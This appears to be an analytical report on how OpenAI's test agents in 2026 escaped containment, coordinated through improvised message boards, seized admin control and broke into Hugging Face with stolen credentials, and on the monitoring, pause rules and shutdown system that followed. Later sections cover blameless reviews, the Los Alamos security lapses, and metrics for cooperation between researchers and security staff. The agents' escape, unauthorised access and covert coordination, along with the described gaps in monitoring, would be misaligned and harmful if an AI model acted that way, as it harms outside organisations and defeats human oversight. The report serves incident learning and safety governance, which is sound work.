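|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | "An internal team" | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Suspicious network activity came from a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test could continue |
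| 5 July | Leaders of incident detection and response | Someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Had the service rebuilt; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual use of credentials came from the same cybersecurity test | Began stopping the test |
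| 20 July | Responders at both companies | The same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations | Connected the two incidents |

The first row is the vaguest because the team could have been researchers, security staff or infrastructure engineers, and the report doesn't describe the people they told.

The on-call decision of 27 June is easier to understand because the test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Signs of hacking may therefore have looked like normal test activity. The agents had taken administrator control of the internal service on 26 June, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the June alert among the signs that the company failed to act on.

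OpenAI reports that on 5 July the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. Information therefore seems to have been lost within incident response, as well as between the team that saw the first signs in May and everyone else. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, but the agents started another on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

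Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents running on a model Hugging Face could not yet identify. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but an agent was still able to create a new administrator account at 16:48.

The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some while dealing with its own break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part the following day.

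### The changes OpenAI announced

The technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says they "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident.

Some of the remedies were already in use by then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described a new monitoring system on 18 August 2026. Automated reviewers read an agent's written reasoning and check its actions. When they find something worrying, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together.

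A second limit of 30 minutes then begins. If the teams can't show conclusively within that time that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So if a researcher thinks the alert is harmless but a security engineer isn't sure, the test should stop.

On 27 June, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would have required a reason to let it continue. "This is only a cybersecurity test" might not have been enough, because the alert was about something real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the June alert might not have qualified.

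Joint paging also removes some handovers. Suppose a warning has to pass from a researcher to her manager, then to an on-call engineer and finally to the head of incident response. If each of the three handovers preserves the important part 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches the end intact is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

A page that reaches researchers and security engineers at the same moment avoids most of this loss.

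The technical report describes other changes as plans. OpenAI was developing severity levels for worrying behaviour, such as an agent trying to get round a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. Each level would specify whether staff must escalate and what happens next. The plan covers things that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so a team that saw what the unnamed team saw in May would be required to report it.

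OpenAI also promised to name the teams that must take part in a response and to decide who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart may matter as much as the power to stop a run. In July, the cybersecurity tests resumed two days after OpenAI opened a security incident, while the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board. If someone had been required to approve the restart, they could have asked what the agents had been doing on the service before it crashed.

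In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. When it began moving work to more secure environments, it started with safety and alignment research.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall increase is unclear.

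Together, the two time limits allow an hour between the monitors' discovery and a pause. That is quick for a large company but slow compared with the agents. On 11 July, the agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and had shared working credentials with each other within 26 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

### What happened when an agent escaped again

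The new system had its first known failure on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access had reached a public chatbot while working on a search task. It was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its improvements in August.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the agent's escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Both this article and Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) report that the agent ran for about two and a half hours. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape. Either the alert didn't count as severe, or the staff who were meant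 to step in if the automatic shutdown failed were too slow.

OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for a second time. It said it would restart only after doing more red-teaming and confirming that it had closed the gap. Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient. That is fair for the containment and the shutdown, but detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes.

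OpenAI seems to have set up a route for employees' own observations later than its automated alerts. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The same day, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. This order is a little surprising, since the earliest warning had come from people, but it may be easier to fix a misbehaving agent by a deadline than to change employees' reporting habits.

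In November, OpenAI announced a more dependable way to stop models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks whether a job still has permission when it next tries to use the model. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until service returns. The system already covered all research on frontier models.

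The shutdown switch works in 35 seconds, but people may take up to 30 minutes to decide whether to use it. OpenAI now lets monitors pause a job without a human decision if the risk is high enough. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, work also stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. That rule would have covered the September escape, provided that the shutdown worked.

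Frontier training had begun to resume by 23 October, when OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment that the company's own models had tried to break. These accounts mostly describe technical controls, but a fast stop button helps a researcher with a vague suspicion only if she knows she may ask someone to press it.

### Missing channels or missing monitors

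One reading is that OpenAI had the information it needed but failed to pass it on. People saw unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and responders saw a message board two weeks before. If the leaders had known both facts on 5 July, they would have had three related signs instead of one broken service, and a good reason to keep the tests switched off. They might still have restarted them, because nobody had seen agents do anything like this before and cheating on tests was a familiar problem at OpenAI.

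The other reading is that the company mainly lacked tools. Its systems for reading models' reasoning already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised the monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with help from AI tools that sort through its security records.

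This second reading has a lot in its favour. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there noticed the renewed activity between 8 July and the alert of 19 July. If nobody did, there was no warning to pass on, however good the reporting channel.

But OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring would have achieved deserves some caution. For its investigation, the company tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident is weak evidence of what monitoring would have caught at the time. An alert also doesn't guarantee that a test will be stopped. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June and people investigated, but the test went on. Better monitors would have helped most if the new rule about pausing had been introduced with them.

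Neither reading requires distrust. In May, the team may have kept quiet because it feared trouble, reported to someone who didn't understand, or assumed that the behaviour was ordinary cheating. The published documents would look the same under all three explanations, and only the first clearly involves distrust. The case is therefore good evidence that channels and authority matter alongside tools, but weak evidence about trust.

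Outside investigators can't settle the question either. METR and the research firm Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI had asked, so they didn't cover the missed warnings of May, June and 5 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

### The blameless review

To learn why people acted as they did, an organisation needs them to describe their actions honestly. In a blameless post-incident review, participants assume that their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew at the time, and look for the conditions that made a bad decision seem reasonable. The organisation promises not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that the review uncovers. Software companies such as Google and Etsy helped popularise the practice, which draws on aviation and medicine.

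A laboratory holding such a review of a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June might choose a facilitator who doesn't manage anyone involved. It might invite the on-call engineer, the researchers who ran the test and whoever had seen the earlier signs. The facilitator would collect the logs and messages before the meeting, because memories change quickly once people know the outcome.

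The group first builds a timeline of what each person could see. The facilitator asks the engineer, "What made it seem safe to continue?" instead of "Why didn't you stop it?", because the second question could make him defensive. The engineer might answer that the alert looked normal for a hacking test, that his instructions didn't mention agents talking to each other, and that stopping the test required approval from a research leader who was asleep. The researcher might add that she had seen the same behaviour a month earlier and mentioned it in a channel that no security engineer reads.

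A good review would produce a list of repairs, each with an owner and a date, rather than conclude that the engineer misjudged the alert and send him on a course. The repairs would be to add unauthorised communication to the instructions, let on-call staff pause any test without approval, and move reports of odd behaviour to a shared channel. Both teams should get the written account, and a month later someone should check whether the repairs have been made, perhaps by staging a harmless false alarm.

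If someone stole data or deliberately switched off the monitoring, the laboratory needs an investigation separate from the blameless review. Senior managers can't use the blameless method to escape responsibility, since a review may well find that they approved a dangerous test without enough protection.

The evidence that this approach increases reporting is encouraging but indirect. The best-known figures come from Danish air traffic control. A law passed in 2001 let controllers report incidents in confidence and without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents can hardly have become 60 times as common, so most of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so the promise of immunity doesn't explain the whole increase.

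The hospital studies of error reporting suggest the same thing, but they compared the everyday atmosphere of different units and didn't test the effect of introducing blameless reviews. No published study seems to have tested blameless reviews between the security and research teams of an AI laboratory.

They might also be harder to run there. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Engineers who expect lawyers to read their words will choose them carefully. The dismissal of the three safety researchers could also make some staff doubt a promise of immunity.

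A laboratory could find out whether its reviews work by recording how long each warning takes to get from the first person who notices a problem to the first person with the authority to stop it. At OpenAI, what the unnamed team saw around 26 May had not reached the leaders of incident response by 5 July, about 40 days later. If that delay falls to hours and the number of reports rises, people are probably speaking more freely, but if only the automated alerts get faster, the reviews may not have changed much.

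## What makes the collaboration last

An incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 gives security staff and researchers an obvious reason to cooperate. That reason weakens as people change jobs and new deadlines arrive, so habits formed soon after the incident may be gone within a year. Few researchers have followed these teams long enough to see which habits last. Two of the most useful studies are of software developers, one lasting a year and the other eight months.

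### A year after a security test

In *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016) followed 37 people who built a web dashboard for a large software company. The group worked in seven teams on three continents and knew little about security. The company hired consultants, who spent two months attacking the product and reading its code. They entered the flaws in the developers' own tracking system, and a month later one consultant taught a three-day workshop for 23 of the 37.

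The consultants found 56 flaws, 24 of them critical. Developers fixed 4% before the workshop and about 77% in the two months after it. Türpe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the increase.

Judged by repairs alone, the workshop went well. But when the researchers interviewed 14 members of the group six to ten months later, the developers said they were more aware of security but couldn't point to any specific change in how they worked. One team had added a few general security questions to a checklist. Nobody could name a security expert in the group or a person responsible for the product's security.

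The developers had no extra time for security, and one said of such work that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Their managers wanted fewer open flaws and asked for nothing more once the number had fallen. They thought that training was enough and that each team should look after its own security. The workshop hadn't helped much, because the instructor explained attacks well but rarely joined discussions about how to fix flaws or organise the work afterwards.

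*Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), apparently a fuller account of the same fieldwork, adds that members of the group admitted they needed to change but defended the structure that kept them from changing. They handled the flaws through their existing routine for stabilising the product, then went on developing features as before. A research group could easily treat a red team's visit the same way, fixing every flaw the team found and then starting its next experiment without asking anyone about security.

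### Eight months inside a development team

The second study had a more encouraging result. Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*, placed a doctoral student in a software company, where he worked three days a week as an ordinary engineer. About two months before he arrived, managers had told his team of five software engineers to adopt a secure development process.

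For the first three months, this made little difference. Two engineers worked separately through lists of tasks taken from published security frameworks. The tasks weren't in the team's regular work plan, and colleagues heard about them only in brief morning updates. One of the engineers, who had a security background, complained that nobody was acting on his findings.

He then drew up a threat model for one of the team's products and showed it to everyone. He also introduced a scoring exercise, in which each engineer rated the risk of a flaw and anyone with an unusual score had to explain it. When one engineer tried to save time by agreeing with the others, the lead engineer insisted on hearing a reason. The security specialist learned from the discussions too. Among other things, he found out that a secret key was on a public server because of an old installation method that the team now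 used only for its own tests. The team moved the key to an internal server.

Over the following months, engineers began to check user input without being told to, and one warned another team about a possible flaw in its application. The team recorded 15 security problems besides the framework tasks. It approved eight for repair and scheduled six of them, but urgent customer requests later displaced two of the six. Even the lead engineer, after adding some security work to the plan, then suggested including some "real tickets". The team also tried a tool that checked third-party libraries for known flaws, but turned it off by default after it stopped engineers from merging their code.

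Besides observing, the student found one of the first flaws and helped build demonstrations of several attacks, so the team had more security help than usual. The team also made security-related products, which may have made it more receptive. The observations ended after eight months, so the study can't show whether the new habits outlasted his placement.

Newer research hasn't gone much further. The 2023 study of champions by Gutfleisch and colleagues also covered a single company, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI researchers and their security team.

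### How the US weapons laboratories lost trust

The US nuclear weapons laboratories provide a much longer record. They belong to the Department of Energy, and contractors run them. The oldest, Los Alamos, designed the first atomic bombs.

In 1999 Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, came under suspicion of passing nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and the judge apologised for the conditions of his detention. In May 2000, two hard drives containing weapons secrets had also gone missing from the laboratory. They turned up more than a month later in an area investigators had already searched twice.

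The department responded with strict new rules for all its laboratories, including those that did no classified work. John Hamre, who led an inquiry into the problem, wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that many of the rules were misguided or misapplied, and that they lowered morale.

Hamre's Commission on Science and Security reported in May 2002 that collaboration between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged". It had met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security officer who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. The two groups disagreed about what needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it.

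According to Hamre, security staff believed that scientists didn't appreciate the threats and needed detailed rules, while scientists believed that security staff cared more about demonstrating compliance than protecting secrets. These beliefs could easily reinforce each other. A scientist who ignored a pointless rule would confirm the security officer's low opinion of scientists, and the officer might respond with another pointless rule.

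The commission regarded both trust and better tools as necessary. It wanted each laboratory's director to be responsible for both science and security. It recommended joint groups to make security decisions, temporary staff exchanges, and stronger protection for the most sensitive work instead of uniform rules. It also criticised a slow, paper-based security system and called for better technology to control access and analyse data.

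In June 2002 the department said it had adopted or was adopting many of the recommendations. Witkowsky, the commission's director, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was too early to measure any results.

### The disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director stopped all but critical work at the laboratory.

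By mid-August, unconfirmed reports were circulating that the disks had never existed, as Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004) noted. The reports were correct. The inventory contained numbers for two disks that nobody had made, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The employees responsible later falsified records to hide the mistake.

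Nearly 90% of the laboratory's activities were low-risk, and all of these had permission to resume by 18 August. The most dangerous work took much longer to resume, and the shutdown officially ended only on 27 May 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, gave an upper limit of $370 million.

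GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The lower estimate left out some support costs, and the higher one counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed, even if most of its staff were back at work.

NNSA (2005) confirmed that the disks had never existed. It still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory to $2.9 million, a third of the maximum for the year, because of poor control of classified material and serious safety problems.

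Safety was a large part of the reason for the ten-month shutdown, along with the search for disks that turned out not to exist. Reviews of the more hazardous work found 430 problems that had to be addressed before work resumed and 3,047 less urgent ones. The laboratory also destroyed classified disks and drives, reducing its stock from about 35,000 to 20,000, and moved the rest into 20 central stores run by security specialists. This improvement had a good chance of lasting because it left fewer disks to lose and didn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm.

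It didn't end the security failures, however. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory in 2006.

Distrust lasted even longer. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) described a "persistent level of mistrust" between NNSA staff and laboratory scientists. A senior employee at Los Alamos needed three or four signatures and a written justification to take a laptop home. When the council asked where such procedures came from, even managers couldn't say. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories said people did fewer experiments because the paperwork made them harder.

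*Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (National Academies, 2020) found that relations between the laboratories and their government overseers had improved. Staff partly credited joint training, planning and problem-solving. The improvement was clearest among senior managers, while some laboratory scientists still didn't know whose approval they needed. The 2013 and 2020 reports are mainly about the laboratories and their overseers, so they are only indirect evidence about how scientists work with their own security staff.

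### How far AI companies resemble the weapons laboratories

Frontier laboratories also have a few extremely valuable secrets, such as model weights, among much less sensitive work. Hamre compared the weapons laboratories' secrets to islands in an ocean, and warned that an organisation that tried to protect the whole ocean would protect the islands badly. A frontier laboratory that responded to a theft of weights by imposing the same rules on every notebook would repeat the department's mistake of 2000.

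AI companies also stop work after incidents, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. They could avoid one of Los Alamos's errors by recording lost hours from the first day of a stoppage. When NNSA asked the laboratory to correct its time records for only the period since October 2004, it replied that the task would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

The comparison with Los Alamos is weaker on who makes the rules. Los Alamos had to satisfy a contractor, NNSA, the Department of Energy and Congress, which helps to explain why bad procedures lasted so long. An AI company's security and research teams usually answer to the same chief executive, who can abolish a bad rule quickly. Broken trust might therefore take less time to repair, provided that someone tells the chief executive about the problem.

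Almost all of Los Alamos's important programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, and no competitor had taken its customers in the meantime. An AI company that stopped its main work for ten months could fall far behind its competitors, so its managers would be more tempted to restart before anyone understood the problem. Its researchers can also leave for a rival, whereas a nuclear weapons designer has few other employers, so the company might first learn how much they resent a rule when several of them resign.

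Weights are also harder to keep track of than disks, because a thief can copy them without removing the original. A frontier laboratory therefore can't rely on counting copies, and needs its researchers to mention anything odd about how someone is using the weights.

### Conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases and in the research on champions. None of the evidence comes from an experiment that added one condition and left the others unchanged.

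The evidence is strongest for setting time aside, although it is only moderate. The developers whom Türpe and colleagues followed had no extra time, and their routines didn't change. In the other company, security work had little effect while it was outside the regular plan. The security specialist there had reported some of the flaws before but hadn't had time to demonstrate them. Gutfleisch and colleagues likewise found that champions needed more resources. An AI company could reserve a fixed share of each research plan for security, so that the work doesn't compete with a new experiment every week.

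There is also moderate evidence that collaboration fails without support from managers, but less evidence that this support is enough. Tuladhar and colleagues thought the order from management was necessary, yet it achieved little until the engineers began to discuss their own product. Most of this evidence is about the managers of developers. Support from security managers probably matters too, although none of these studies tested that. A head of security who judges staff by the number of reviews they finish gives them little reason to spend time learning how an experiment works.

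The evidence for repeated shared work is fairly weak, since it comes from one team's scoring exercises and the recollections of people at the weapons laboratories. But the two sources are consistent, and the single workshop in the study by Türpe and colleagues changed much less. Shared work also gives people a reason to meet when nothing has gone wrong, so a security engineer and a researcher who update a threat model together every month will know each other before the first emergency.

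Evidence that researchers need to see a benefit is weaker still. Engineers in both software companies gave security a low priority partly because customers couldn't see it. The leader of the OWASP champion programme won managers back by showing how security features would help their teams. Tuladhar and colleagues describe a benefit that developers would appreciate. When the security specialist questioned how a colleague was using an encryption library, the team discovered that the mistake could also have made the program run out of memory. But no study has compared groups that saw such benefits with groups that didn't.

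The last condition is that links between the teams survive when people leave or the company reorganises. This is plausible but almost untested. Suppose that a security engineer and a researcher each have a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still there after three years is

(0.8 × 0.8)³ = 0.26

If four such pairs connect the two teams, and people leave independently, the chance that at least one pair remains is

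1 − (1 − 0.26)⁴ = 0.70

Even this is optimistic, because a reorganisation can separate all four pairs in one day. It is safer to tie some of the work to jobs instead of friendships. For instance, whoever leads a research group could meet its security partner every month. When one of them leaves, the other can introduce the successor.

Routines can outlive the people who started them. The engineers whom Tuladhar and colleagues observed still used scripts that former employees had written, though the lead engineer admitted he had no idea how one of them worked. The disadvantage is that people can end up following procedures that nobody can explain, as staff at the weapons laboratories did. A security team should therefore write down the reason for each routine as well as the steps, and occasionally check whether the reason still applies.

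### What to measure

An organisation can track its collaboration with a few simple measures, but each of them can improve while the relationship gets worse:

| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers first consult security | Before they obtain data or reserve a cluster | They may send an early message to satisfy a rule and leave out the difficult parts |
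| Reports from researchers | More reports of small problems and near misses | There may simply be more problems, or a new rule may produce trivial reports |
| Time taken to decide on exceptions | Most answers within a day, with few long waits | Approvers may stop reading requests, or researchers may stop making them |
| Workarounds found | Fewer, after the security team has fixed what caused them | Nobody may be looking, or researchers may be hiding them better |
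| Flaws repaired | The same kind of flaw stops coming back | Teams may fix the listed flaws and go on making new ones |

As in Edmondson's hospital study, the number of reports is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many problems went unreported. Comparing reports with automated alerts provides a rough one. Suppose that monitoring catches 60 anomalies in a year, and researchers had separately reported 12 of them. Researchers therefore reported about 20% of the anomalies that the security team can check. If they reported 20 anomalies altogether, then

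estimated total = 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that researchers are no more likely to notice an anomaly that monitoring catches than one it misses. If monitoring and researchers both mainly catch the obvious anomalies, their catches will overlap too much and the true total will be higher than 100. Researchers may also not report an anomaly once they know about an alert, which would make their reporting rate look too low. The security team should therefore count only reports that researchers made before they heard about the alert.

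Averages can hide the delays that people remember. If a security team decides 90 exception requests in an hour each and ten in 30 days each, the median is one hour and the mean is about three days. Neither figure shows that ten researchers waited a month, or includes anyone who gave up before asking. The team could publish its longest waits alongside the median, and ask a few researchers each quarter whether they had wanted an exception but not requested it.

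The best way to count workarounds is through confidential interviews run by someone who doesn't decide on punishments. The first round will probably find many, which a manager may mistake for a sudden collapse in security. A later fall in the count is good news only if the interviewers asked the same questions and the security team can explain which workarounds disappeared and why. For example, it is progress if researchers stopped sharing a key because the security team now issues new accounts in an hour.

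Complete records can still be inaccurate, as the Los Alamos inventory showed. Each month, an AI company could pick a few early consultations at random, perhaps ten, and ask both the researcher and the security engineer what changed as a result. If neither can remember, the recorded date of the first meeting is weak evidence that the consultation was useful.

Rewards can make all of these measures less reliable. At the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, about 70% of the contractor's fee depended on annual evaluations, but only 6–10% of that portion depended directly on the quality of science and engineering. The National Research Council warned that, where trust had broken down, managers might concentrate almost entirely on whatever earned most of the money. A company that paid bonuses for early consultations could expect staff to hold many short meetings to earn them. It would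 probably learn more by using the figures to choose which groups to visit.

The most direct way to check whether a collaboration will last is to see what happens when its main supporter is away. If a research group's security partner takes a month's leave, the company can track how many questions the researchers ask that month, how early they ask them and who answers. If they ask none, that would suggest they had a good relationship with one person but not with the rest of the security team.
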